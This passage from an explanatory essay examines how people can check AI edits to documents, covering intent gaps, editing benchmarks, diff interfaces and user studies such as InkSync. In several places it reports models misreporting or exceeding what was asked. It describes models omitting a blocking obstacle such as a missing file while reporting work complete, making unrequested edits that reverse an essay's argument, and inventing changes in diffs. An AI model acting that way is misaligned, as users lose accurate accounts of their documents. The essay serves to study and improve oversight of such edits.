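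A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still be right to overrule it when she has information the AI wasn't given. For example, when the patient asks about swimming and means a borewell, a doctor who knows her can see that the draft is wrong for her, even if the doctor is no better at medicine than the model.

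## How output departs from what the user meant, and how to show it

The drafts about swimming went wrong because nobody had told the software where the patient swims, a fact that a doctor who knows the patient can supply. People who use AI for their own writing often know the missing fact themselves. They may leave it out of the request without noticing, then get a fluent draft that is wrong in a way they find hard to name. To check such a draft, they have to compare it with what they meant as well as know the subject, and often the only record of what they meant is the request they typed.

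### Execution, evaluation and envisioning

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) described two distances between a person and a machine. Designers usually call them Norman's gulfs, after Donald Norman, who developed the idea further. The *gulf of execution* lies between a person's goal and how she has to specify it to the system. A writer who wants the footnotes in a long report to restart at 1 in each chapter knows what she wants, but she has to find the setting. The *gulf of evaluation* is the difficulty of telling from a system's output what it did and whether that matches the goal. After the writer changes the setting, the first chapter looks right, but she can't see from there whether the cross-references in chapter nine still point to the right notes.

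Hutchins and colleagues compared interfaces that put the object on the screen and let people work on it with conversational interfaces, where the software stands between the person and the object and describes what it has done. Chat assistants are a return to the conversational kind. A writer who types "restart the footnotes in each chapter" no longer has to hunt for the setting, so the gulf of execution nearly closes. But the gulf of evaluation may widen, because she receives a reworked document and a message that the footnotes are fixed.

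Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that language models have added another difficulty, the *gulf of envisioning*, which is the distance between what a user wants and an instruction that would make the model produce it. Their example is a person who types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets something generic. A better prompt would specify a heartwarming toast for a best friend's retirement party, about five minutes long, with a humorous twist and a good wish for the golf course. The interface allows her to type all of that, but she has to think of it first.

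Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf into three gaps. In the capability gap, the user doesn't know how to turn the goal into a task. Someone who wants two pages cut to one has to work out which details the summary should keep. The instruction gap concerns wording, since small differences in phrasing can change the output a good deal. The intentionality gap appears when the draft arrives and the user has no standard to judge it by. If she had written the toast herself, she would have decided along the way which stories about Taylor to tell. If she goes straight from a goal to a finished text, she hasn't made those choices and will struggle to say what is missing. They warn that such users may rely too heavily on the model. Their argument draws on older psychology and an analysis of existing interfaces, not on an experiment.

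A later trial gives it some support. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. Among those who used it heavily to produce text, the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher than among people without it. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them as people without the chatbot were with theirs. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people without a firm view may have been more willing to hand over the writing. If so, the neutral essays represented their opinions fairly well.

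### Why a draft misses

A disappointing toast can have at least four causes. The writer's goal may be unformed because she hasn't decided whether to tease Taylor or thank them. Her instruction may be incomplete because she forgot to mention that it is a retirement party. The model may misread what she typed, so that a request for "a toast from the whole team" produces one for several people to read in turn. Or the model may make a change she didn't ask for, such as cutting the story about Las Vegas when she asked for a spelling check of a toast she wrote herself.

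The right repair depends on why the user left a detail open. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and sorted the details that users leave open. A detail is *underconstrained* if any reasonable choice will do, and *underexpressed* if the user has a particular answer in mind but hasn't conveyed it. It is *indeterminate* if the user has no answer yet but would accept some options and reject others on seeing them. Asking "Should it be funny?" works well for an underexpressed detail, but it wastes the time of a user who doesn't mind and may push an undecided user into answering too early. Two short samples, one funny and one grateful, would probably help the undecided user more.

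"Write a toast for Taylor" reads the same in all of these cases, and the user can't always tell from the output what went wrong either. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) collected 18 public accounts by people who had built software with AI. In one, the founder of a design software company failed to get the intended screen layout with six text prompts, then attached a schematic drawing and got it within two more. The drawing may have completed an incomplete instruction or corrected a misreading, and an observer can't tell which. Another user, with no programming experience, rebuilt a project three times, unable to read the generated code well enough to see what had broken.

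Unrequested changes are easier to study than the other causes because researchers can measure the damage by comparing the output with the original document, without knowing what the user was thinking.

### Edits that alter the argument

For their second study, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021 for or against self-driving cars. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) with five instructions, which were to revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct only the grammar, complete the essay, and expand it.

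To compare the revisions, they converted each essay into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They plotted how far and in which direction each revision moved the essay. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and mostly the same way, into an area of the plot where no student's essay lay. Large shifts occurred even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

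Embeddings respond to style as well as content, so a large shift does not prove that the argument changed. Some of the shift came from a change of voice. When told to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, whereas the students' revisions typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. An opinion piece that loses its first-person voice may still argue for the same thing.

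The individual examples are more worrying. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, given the grammar instruction, changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, so the argument no longer makes sense. It also dropped the "perhaps". Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models frequently changed conclusions and that the essays drifted toward supporting the technology.

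The experts' comments complicate this result because they covered claims and evidence as well as wording. A prompt that says "Correct only the grammar" but includes a note asking for better evidence is contradictory, so some of the changes may come from the model following the note. The comments are unlikely to explain all of the changes, since the emotional tone of the essays shifted even more when the models revised without them. The three models were also small and cheap, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the best current systems.

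### What many edits do to a document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested what happens when a person hands a model a long series of edits and checks nothing in between. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including recipes, subtitles, music notation and computer code. Writing out the correct result for every edit would have taken experts a lot of work, so the benchmark uses pairs of edits that undo each other. In one pair, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger.

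The score after *k* edits, which make up *k*/2 such round trips, is the similarity between the original document *s* and the reconstructed one:

$$RS@k(s) = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2})$$

A score of 1 means that all the content has survived. Each type of document has its own similarity measure, which ignores differences that don't affect the meaning. For a recipe, the software extracts the ingredients, the steps and the tips, and gives them weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score. If a round trip damaged the ingredient list enough to cut its part of the score to 0.8 and left the rest intact, the recipe would score

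$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.92$$

The table shows the three strongest of the 19 models, with scores as percentages. A *critical failure* is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
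| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

These three models had lost about 25% of the content on average by the end, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Content was usually lost suddenly rather than gradually. Most round trips did little harm, and critical failures caused more than 80% of the total loss for each of the three models. Checking only the first result would miss many of these failures. With GPT 5.4, 13.9% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, and about 48% of the remaining runs had one later.

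The better models also did damage that is harder to see. Weak models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. One wrong amount in a ledger is harder to spot than half the rows missing. Longer documents were damaged more. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

Nobody asked for any of the differences between the first ledger and the last, but the score doesn't distinguish errors in the merge from other changes the model made along the way. The test also left out the checks that a commercial product might add. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which followed the paper, describes the benchmark as a stress test and not a measure of whether users get their tasks done. Laban and colleagues did give four models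 simple tools for handling files and running code, and all four did worse with them. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models handling it without loss.

Newer models very likely do better. Among OpenAI's models, the final score rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. *WordEval* (2026), which tests editing in Microsoft Word, suggests how more recent systems fail. Anthropic's Opus 5 produced 59 documents that opened properly but were wrong. Four contained a change in the wrong place, and one contained an unrequested change. Far more often, the model edited the right object but gave it the wrong setting, or got the structure wrong. So when given a specific command, a recent model seems to fail mostly by getting the requested edit wrong.

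Longer tasks leave more room for side effects. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on office documents, found that agents often made edits that looked fine locally but broke formulas, validation rules, heading levels or bookmarks. Much of this damage is invisible on the page. If an agent replaced a formula with its current result, the spreadsheet would look correct until somebody changed one of the formula's inputs.

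### Obstacles that go unmentioned

A document can also fall short because the model couldn't do part of the work and left that out of its report. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but on two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

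Suppose a manager asks a model to update the figures in a report from a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet is missing. If the model leaves the old figures in place and reports that the document is ready, the manager sees plausible numbers and a reassuring message. Comparing the report with its earlier version would help only if she thought to look for missing changes. A log of the files the software opened would be more direct because it doesn't depend on the model's account. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions.

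### Putting the request on the screen

Misreadings are easiest to fix before the work starts, so the software could restate the request first. Sato describes a 2023 system for spreadsheet users by Liu and colleagues, which translated the model's code back into plain words so that people could see what it was about to do. This is a stronger check than paraphrasing the user's request, because the code is what the computer will run, while a model can paraphrase a request perfectly and then do something else.

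A model may say "I will shorten the second paragraph and leave the rest alone," but the user can't be sure it did so until something checks the result against that statement. *RevGuard* (2026) proposes edit contracts, which software uses to check whether a model had authority to make a given change to a document. A contract limited to the second paragraph could catch a change to the fourth, but it wouldn't establish that the new second paragraph still makes the same point.

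The restatement also has to be at a useful level of detail. *Making Abstraction Concrete* (Min, Hollan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "gulf of abstraction" for a mismatch between the level at which a person is thinking and the level at which the system presents information. "I will improve the flow" is too general for a writer to object to, and a list of 60 replaced words is too detailed if she wants to know whether the edits changed her argument.

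Restating an incomplete request doesn't add what it lacks. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest an interface that has the requirements for a given kind of text built in and prompts the user for whatever is missing, with questions like "who is your audience?" The software could instead list the assumptions behind its draft. The reply about swimming could include the line "Assumes the patient swims in a pool", which the doctor could change to "borewell" before the software revised the draft. That line would take her a second or two to read and would direct her attention to where her knowledge of the patient matters. However, the list would contain only the assumptions the model produced. If "pool" were missing, a tidy list could make the doctor more confident in a draft that is still wrong.

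Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe work that instead gives the model more context about its user, so that she has less to spell out. This should produce better first drafts, but more of the model's assumptions will come from stored information she isn't looking at, which is a further reason to display those assumptions.

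Sato calls a requirement *checkable* if someone could judge the output against it without asking the user for more information. "Under 600 words" and "keep the Las Vegas story" are checkable, but "make it warmer" is not. In the accounts Sato compared, the AI systems acted immediately on the checkable requirements. However, the people coding the accounts could already see how each one ended, which may have influenced their coding.

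Users may also want the list to stay next to the output as the work continues. In some of Sato's accounts, corrections were undone later, after the user had asked for something unrelated. Sato proposes a ledger of requirements the user has confirmed and sets four conditions it should meet. Sato reviewed the documentation of 12 existing mechanisms, such as chatbots' memory features, and found none that was documented as meeting all four.

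The evidence is less clear on how often current models drop a requirement. Sato tested two of them by setting a requirement, making another request and then inspecting the result. The models kept the requirement in all 23 trials that could be judged. However, a model with a failure rate of around 12% could still produce 23 clean trials, and a three-step exchange is much shorter than the projects in the accounts.

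Subramonyam and colleagues describe how Spellburst, a tool for artists who write code, inserts a comment where a prompt changed the code. A text editor could do the same with a margin note linking each change to the instruction behind it. A change without an instruction would then stand out, unless the model invented a reason for it.

### Flagging changes of meaning

Readers rarely go back to the source to see whether a qualification survived. In one sample of health research, 81% of news stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not. Kaliutau (2026) cites these figures in *Same Change, Different Meaning* as background to a test of a language model that might catch such changes earlier. The model compares a text with its revision and judges whether the meaning is the same.

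Kaliutau took 80 passages and planted one change in each, altering the certainty, frequency or precision that a claim expressed. In one passage, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent", which a measurement of 1.49 would contradict. Four models judged each planted change under three conditions. In the first, the rest of the passage stayed as it was. In the second, a model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The third used the same reworded passages but added to the judge's instructions a checklist of things to check, such as qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and causal claims. The right verdict was always to reject the passage, so every approval in the table is an error.

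| Judge | Only the planted change | Rewritten passage | Rewritten passage with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

Among passages with a valid verdict in both conditions, rewriting the surrounding text raised false approvals by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points, depending on the judge. The checklist lowered them by 24.0 to 76.0 points. Kaliutau also reviewed 24 of the rewrites and found a possible further shift in meaning in 20, so the judges approved more passages even though the rewriting may have given them more reasons to reject them.

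The models sometimes noticed the planted change. DeepSeek rejected a passage in which "often" had become "always", then approved the rewritten version but called the difference minor. With the checklist, it rejected that version too. The short instruction was only to check whether the meaning was preserved, while the checklist made clear that a change in certainty counts. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a stricter standard rather than better detection.

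As with Reviewer B's extra catches, the false approvals need to be weighed against how often the judges rejected good text. In Kaliutau's test, the judges accepted 909 of 924 harmless revisions, but these changed only a heading and were much easier to judge than a faithful paraphrase. Of the 15 wrong rejections, 8 came from GLM when it had the checklist, which hints that the stricter standard leads to more wrong rejections. The test doesn't show how many faithful rewrites a checklist would flag, and users would soon ignore a tool that flagged most of them.

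The audit used models as judges, so it provides no evidence on whether human editors would be distracted by the rewording in the same way or would have a better sense of which qualifications matter. It does show a problem for software that lets one model rewrite a text and another approve it. If the writer sees the second model's approval as a green tick, she has less reason to look at the sentence herself. Kaliutau recommends keeping the original wording next to the edited sentence so that a reviewer can see what the judge approved, though people may not correct a misreading even when they can see it.

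### When the stated intent is wrong

All these displays compare the output with what the user said she wanted, which may be incomplete or out of date. Many people, like the journalist who did her thinking in the first draft, discover what they want as they work. Subramonyam and colleagues cite an early study of artists drawing still lifes. Those who handled and rearranged the objects before settling on a composition produced work that experts rated more original.

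A person who asks for a funny toast may realise, after reading the draft, that she wanted to thank Taylor. A screen that checks the draft against her request would still show a perfect match. She can change the request, but she should be a little suspicious of her reasons. People tend to fixate on the first solution they see, so if her new intention happens to fit the draft, she may have discovered what she wanted, or the draft may just have influenced her.

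Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from firm commitments. If the interface let her, a writer could mark the Las Vegas story as something that must stay and the humour as something she is trying out. The software could then warn her when an edit removes the story, and let her change her mind about the jokes without treating the change as an error.

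## Showing each edit before it is accepted

Software can warn a writer that an edit removes the Las Vegas story from her toast only if it has identified which words the edit removes. Chat assistants usually leave her to find the changes herself. If she pastes in the toast and asks for a spelling check, she gets a complete new toast and has to compare it with the old one to see what else changed. A *visible edit* shows a proposed change against the original text so that the writer can accept or reject it. The software produces it with a *diff*, a computed display of what was removed from and added to a text or file. Programmers have reviewed each other's code this way for decades, and office workers know something similar as Track Changes in Microsoft Word.

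In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) surveyed 64 professionals, most of whom used chatbots to edit documents. When the chatbot returned a new version, 86% worked parts of it into their own draft by hand, and 17% copied all of it. The researchers then built InkSync, an editor that shows GPT-4's suggestions as visible edits, and ran two experiments on it. GPT-4 is now an old model, but these experiments are still among the most direct tests of this kind of interface.

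### From two strings to a marked sentence

In InkSync, the model returns a list of edits instead of a new document. Each edit contains the exact passage to replace and its replacement. If the original passage doesn't appear word for word in the draft, the software discards the edit. This also removes suggestions for passages the writer has changed while the model was working.

This format limits side effects even before anyone reviews the edits. Text outside the quoted passages stays the same, so the model can't drop a paragraph it wasn't editing. The format also seems to help models stay on task. *SummExecEdit* (2024) had models insert factual errors into summaries, either by rewriting the summary or by naming a passage to replace. Claude 3 Opus produced nearly 18% more controlled, high-quality edits when it named the passage. Models could give line numbers instead, but *To Diff or Not to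 Diff?* (2026) found that they struggle to give correct ones for code, even when the lines are numbered.

Suppose a writer asks for a tighter style, and the model proposes replacing "The drug may reduce pain in some patients" with "The drug reduces pain in patients". The editing software then has to determine which words to mark. The classic method finds the *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of words that appear in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Words on the list stay unmarked. The remaining words are marked as deletions if they are in the old version and as insertions if they are in the new one.

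To find the list, the software compares ever longer beginnings of the two sentences. Let *L(i, j)* be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first *i* old words and the first *j* new words. It is zero if either number is zero. Otherwise

$$L(i,j)=\begin{cases}L(i-1,\,j-1)+1 & \text{if old word } i \text{ equals new word } j\\ \max\big(L(i-1,\,j),\;L(i,\,j-1)\big) & \text{if they differ}\end{cases}$$

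For the drug sentence, this gives the following table, with old words down the side and new words along the top.

| | The | drug | reduces | pain | in | patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **drug** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **may** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **reduce** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **pain** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **in** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
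| **some** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **patients** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The software then walks back from the bottom right corner. Where the two words match, it keeps the word and moves diagonally. Where they differ, it moves to a neighbouring cell with the same number. A step up deletes the old word in that row, and a step left inserts the new word in that column. So it keeps "patients", deletes "some", and keeps "in" and "pain". At "reduce" and "reduces" it could go either way, and going left first puts the deleted words before the inserted one, as most editors do. The writer sees:

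The drug ~~may reduce~~ **reduces** pain in ~~some~~ patients.

The old sentence has eight words, the new one has six and they share five, so the shortest list of changes has 8 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 4 entries. InkSync uses a similar method, Levenshtein distance, which also allows one word to replace another in a single step. InkSync shows the marks in the text or, if the writer prefers, in a box that opens when she points at the passage.

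The diff shows only two small marks, but the edits make the claim much stronger. The original claim that the drug might help some people has become a claim that it works, apparently for patients in general. If the model had instead proposed "Some patients may find that the drug eases their pain", the meaning would have stayed about the same, yet a diff that ignores capital letters would mark 12 words and leave only "the", "drug" and "pain" unmarked. The amount of colour on the screen is therefore a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed.

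Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026), in *Making Revisions Understandable*, a survey of research on text revision, trace this weakness to string matching, which is fast but often misses paraphrases and moved text. A paragraph that moves from page two to page five appears as a long deletion and a long insertion, so a reviewer could easily overlook a word that changed in the move. Newer methods match passages by meaning and produce edits that are easier to interpret.

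A conventional program is a more reliable way to show what a model changed than the model's own explanation, because it can find every changed word without any risk of inventing one. In *BDiff* (2025), a study of tools for comparing code, raters scored diffs from several programs on a scale from 1 to 6. Diffs written by GPT-5-mini averaged 4.13 and those by the open model Qwen3-32B averaged 1.53, and both models listed changes that weren't there. Current models probably do better, but a model's explanation is still more useful next to the computed diff, where a reviewer can compare the two.

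### How much to put in one edit

Lan and colleagues define an edit as a single coherent change that leaves the text well formed both before and after. Each of the two marks in the drug sentence fits that definition. A writer could accept the first and reject the second, leaving "The drug reduces pain in some patients", which may be what the trial found. Other marks belong together. If "The patient was" becomes "The patients were", accepting only one of the changes leaves a grammatical error.

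Edits can be grouped by purpose as well as by grammar. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026) points out that several small operations may make up one purposeful revision, so counting them separately misrepresents what a writer did. If a model changes "participants" to "patients" 40 times, the reviewer would surely prefer to make one decision. But if one of the 40 refers to healthy volunteers, a single button for all of them makes the error easier to miss.

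Large rewrites cause more trouble. Take this short passage:

> The drug may reduce pain in some patients. Most of them felt better within a week. Two stopped taking it because of nausea.

Suppose a model turns it into one sentence:

> Patients who take the drug experience less pain, usually within seven days, although nausea caused two participants to withdraw.

A word-level diff strikes out 18 of the 23 old words and inserts 14 new ones. The claim is stronger, as before, because "may" and "some" are gone, but they are only two of the 18 struck words, and most of the others don't matter. The diff is meant to save a reviewer from comparing the two versions herself, but here she would do better to ignore the marks and read both versions side by side.

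While preparing an experiment for *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) wanted AI rewrites of research papers that read more persuasively without changing any fact or the strength of any claim. They screened the rewrites with automated checks, and none of 28 whole-paper rewrites passed. The failures included changes to hedges and claims of novelty, and plans presented as achievements. When the model rewrote one paragraph at a time, 70.5% of the edits that could be checked passed.

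That contrast could arise even if the model was no more careful with paragraphs than with whole papers. If each paragraph had a 70.5% chance of passing independently of the others, a ten-paragraph document would pass about 3% of the time, and research papers are much longer. Working by paragraph let Yang and Wang discard a bad paragraph and keep the rest, whereas they had to discard a whole-paper rewrite if it contained one overstated claim. Passing the check didn't guarantee that a text was valid. One of the two researchers examined 30 texts that the main checker had accepted and a second company's model had rejected, and judged 13 of them invalid.

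The size of an edit also depends on the request. According to *MixDetect* (2026), a study of tools that locate AI editing, Grammarly's command to fix any mistakes changes a text only slightly, while its commands to add detail or description change far more. A writer can therefore get smaller diffs by asking for less, but Abdulhai and colleagues found large shifts even under an instruction to make minimal edits.

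InkSync is designed to suggest small edits. It instructs GPT-4 to avoid rewriting whole paragraphs and to quote enough context for each change to make sense. Small edits are easier to judge one by one, but there are more of them. A single request in the studies produced up to 14 suggestions, and the chat panel offered an "Accept All" button. Clicking it is much like what the 17% did when they copied the chatbot's entire version.

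*Think Before You Accept* (2026) reports that many commercial tools usually list their suggestions and then ask once whether to go ahead. In the study's version, students picked the suggestions they liked and the model then revised the draft. A student who agrees to "state the main finding more clearly" has approved a description of the edit before seeing the new wording, which might overstate the finding by leaving out "may".

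Even a small edit can contain two decisions. *D-Diff* (2026) asked programmers to separate changes that belonged to two different updates of the same code. Some lines contained parts of both updates. The tool let people split these lines, but several hardly used the feature or split lines wrongly, and the researchers concluded that the hard part was noticing that a line was mixed. Similarly, changing "may reduce" to "reduces" looks like a correction of the verb but also removes a qualification.

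### Visible edits against plain chat

In InkSync's first experiment, 52 participants customised sales emails for an imaginary travel agency. Each had about five minutes to correct a sloppy template and add recommendations for a particular customer and destination, such as a retired person with limited mobility going to Singapore. Each participant used three of the editor's six versions. In the plain chat version, GPT-4 answered in a side panel and participants made the changes themselves. Another version had the same chat, but showed the suggestions as visible edits in the email.

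| | By hand | Plain chat | Chat with visible edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and informal phrases left | 12.9 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Tailored recommendations | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| "I felt in control" (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Suggestions easy to integrate (1 to 5) | – | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Major factual errors | 3 in 34 emails | 5 in 29 | 5 in 30 |
| Minor factual errors | 9 in 34 emails | 6 in 29 | 15 in 30 |

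Visible edits made the work faster. People using plain chat changed the template more slowly than anyone else, including those who worked by hand, probably because they had to split their attention between two panels. But the researchers measured speed by how much the email had changed from the template, so even a wrong recommendation counted as a change.

The quality gains over plain chat in the table's first two rows were not statistically significant. Emails improved clearly, however, when the editor included a checker that automatically looked for typos and an informal tone. In the version that combined this checker with all the chat features, participants left only 5.2 such problems on average.

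Major factual errors appeared in 14.8% of the emails made with conversational tools and in 6% of the others. (The counts in the paper's error table come to 18 in 126, or 14.3%.) There were only 22 such errors in the whole study, so the gap could be due to chance. A real difference would not be surprising, though, because people who asked GPT-4 for ideas got more of them, and each added recommendation was another chance for an error. One email suggested swimming at Iguazu Falls, where swimming isn't allowed.

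The two kinds of chat each had five major errors. Minor errors were more common with visible edits, but those emails also contained more recommendations. The version with all the features also showed its edits in the text and had only eight minor errors in 35 emails, so the 15 minor errors in the chat with visible edits are weak evidence against showing edits. All of these counts are minimums because the researchers found errors by reviewing a list that GPT-4 had drawn up.

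### Warnings, searches and a later audit

InkSync has three further features for dealing with false statements. The first is a warning that an edit adds unverified information, shown in the menu for accepting the edit. GPT-4 labels each edit, as it produces it, by whether the replacement adds new information. The model only has to detect new information, which is easier than determining whether it is true. Researchers labelled 200 edits by hand without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets matched 97.5% of the time.

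The second feature is a "Verify" button next to the warning. It produces a few search queries that open in a browser, and the writer can then mark the edit as verified, incorrect or uncertain before deciding whether to accept it. The third is an audit view for use after editing. It highlights all the text in the latest version that came from the model, in yellow if the model reported new information and in grey otherwise. The software tracks this text as the writer keeps editing by comparing successive saved versions character by character.

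The second experiment, with 35 participants, tested these features on the same kind of email. To make sure there were errors to catch, the researchers secretly told GPT-4 to introduce subtle falsehoods in every other reply. They also chose destinations that the mostly American participants were unlikely to know well (Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia). Each participant edited one email without warnings, then another with warnings and the verification button, and finally spent five minutes auditing an email from the earlier tasks.

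| | Without warnings | With warnings and verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong edits suggested per email | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Wrong edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of wrong edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

Overreliance, the share of inaccurate edits that participants accepted, fell from 76.6% to 56.5%, a drop of about a quarter. The paper's introduction calls this a 44% reduction in the inaccurate edits accepted, but 44% is the share that participants did not accept.

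Some of that fall may be due to practice, since the tasks always came in the same order. Participants may also have become suspicious of the system after several minutes in which about half of its suggestions were wrong. Randomizing the task order would have dealt with this. The study also doesn't report how many accurate suggestions participants rejected. If the warnings made participants reject everything unfamiliar, they would resemble Reviewer B, who caught more errors mainly by rejecting more drafts. The searches probably improved some judgments by giving people new facts, but the published numbers can't show how much.

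The audit caught more of the errors. Among emails that participants had edited with verification and then audited, 73% of the wrong edits were either kept out or detected. If verification had already stopped 43.5%, the auditors must have found about half of the rest. They only labelled these errors "incorrect", so someone would still have had to fix the emails. An editor checking a colleague's report while busy with other work would probably find fewer errors, because the auditors had nothing else to do, were told to verify every highlighted passage, and worked on emails that the researchers had selected because they contained both true and false additions.

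In both editing tasks, participants saw the edits marked in the text, so the 23.4% is the result for visible edits without further help. People accepted more than three out of four false statements even though each one was marked on the screen. The improvement came from verification and auditing.

That is a hard test for a diff, because the marks could not have revealed the errors. A highlighted sentence about a hotel in Jordan shows that the model added the hotel, but the reader has to look elsewhere to learn whether it exists. In the drug sentence, if the original is right, the marks contain everything a reader needs to see that the revision overstates the claim. InkSync's experiments mostly concern false additions, so they offer little evidence about distorted claims, where a diff ought to help most.

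InkSync's other features may not help much with distorted claims either. The revised drug sentence contains no new fact in the ordinary sense, so a model could reasonably classify it as rephrasing and give no warning. The audit view highlights what the model added to the final text, so it doesn't show deleted words. An auditor might see "reduces" in grey, but not that "may" and "some" were removed.

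The claim that a diff by itself makes people catch more errors is plausible but unproven, because no published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of making edits visible. The comparison between InkSync's two chats comes closest, but participants who saw visible edits could also accept them with a click instead of typing them in. A proper test would give everyone the same revised text, with the same seeded errors and the same button for accepting each change, but mark the changes for only half of the participants. The errors should include distorted claims as well as invented facts, and the revision should also contain some harmless edits so that researchers could count how many good changes people reject.

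### Highlighted changes that people skim

Later writing tools suggest that people like visible edits but often don't read them closely. *TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor for long documents that arranges a text as a tree of sections and outlines. Before any AI edit takes effect, a window shows the original on the left and the highlighted changes on the right. The user can accept the edit, or modify it first and see the highlights update.

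Twelve university students used both TreeWriter and Google Docs with Google's Gemini assistant to edit a 4,000-word article and write a short essay. They rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 with TreeWriter and 3.75 with Google Docs. One student said TreeWriter's highlighted changes reduced the time and effort of comparing versions. Another, working in Google Docs, asked whether he could use an external diff tool. The products also differ in other ways, including TreeWriter's tree structure, so it is unclear how much of the difference in ratings was due to the highlighting.

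Even so, many of the students said that they often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely. Zhang and colleagues didn't plant errors or count how many got through, so we can't tell how much harm this did. One student did notice that the AI had turned a point about plagiarism into one about cheating, which shows that people who look can catch small substitutions that change an argument.

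In a separate two-month trial, eight researchers used TreeWriter for a review paper and two grant applications. One of them found it hard to tell human writing from AI writing in sections drafted by someone else. The marks showing an edit disappear once a co-author accepts it, so only a lasting record of who wrote what could show this later.

Usage logs show how often people open a diff, but not how carefully they read it. *PaperDebugger* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. Between May 2025 and January 2026, users viewed 4,593 diffs, copied 3,214 suggestions and inserted 2,697 changes directly. Hou, Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that users inspect changes before applying them. Many no doubt do, but copies and insertions together outnumber the diffs viewed. Some users may have taken text without opening the diff,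 or both copied and inserted the same suggestion.

### What code reviewers do with a visible patch

The largest experiment on showing AI edits to reviewers took place at Meta, where a colleague must review each programmer's code before it goes into use. The reviewer leaves comments, and the programmer responds. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and proposes a patch, a small change to the code to address the comment. The tool displays a patch if it passes automated tests or the reviewer approves it.

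Meta ran two randomised trials in late 2024 to make sure the patches wouldn't slow reviews down. Both compared reviews that had patches from GPT-4o with reviews that had none. In the first trial, reviewers could see the patches beneath their own comments. In the second, the software collapsed each patch for reviewers, who could open it, but still showed it to the author.

| Change compared with no AI patches | Patch visible to reviewers | Patch collapsed for reviewers |
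|---|---|---|
| Time the code spent in review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.42% (p = 0.86) |
| Time reviewers spent looking at it | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.24% (p = 0.66) |
| Share of eligible comments whose patch the author applied | 10.71% | 10.53% |

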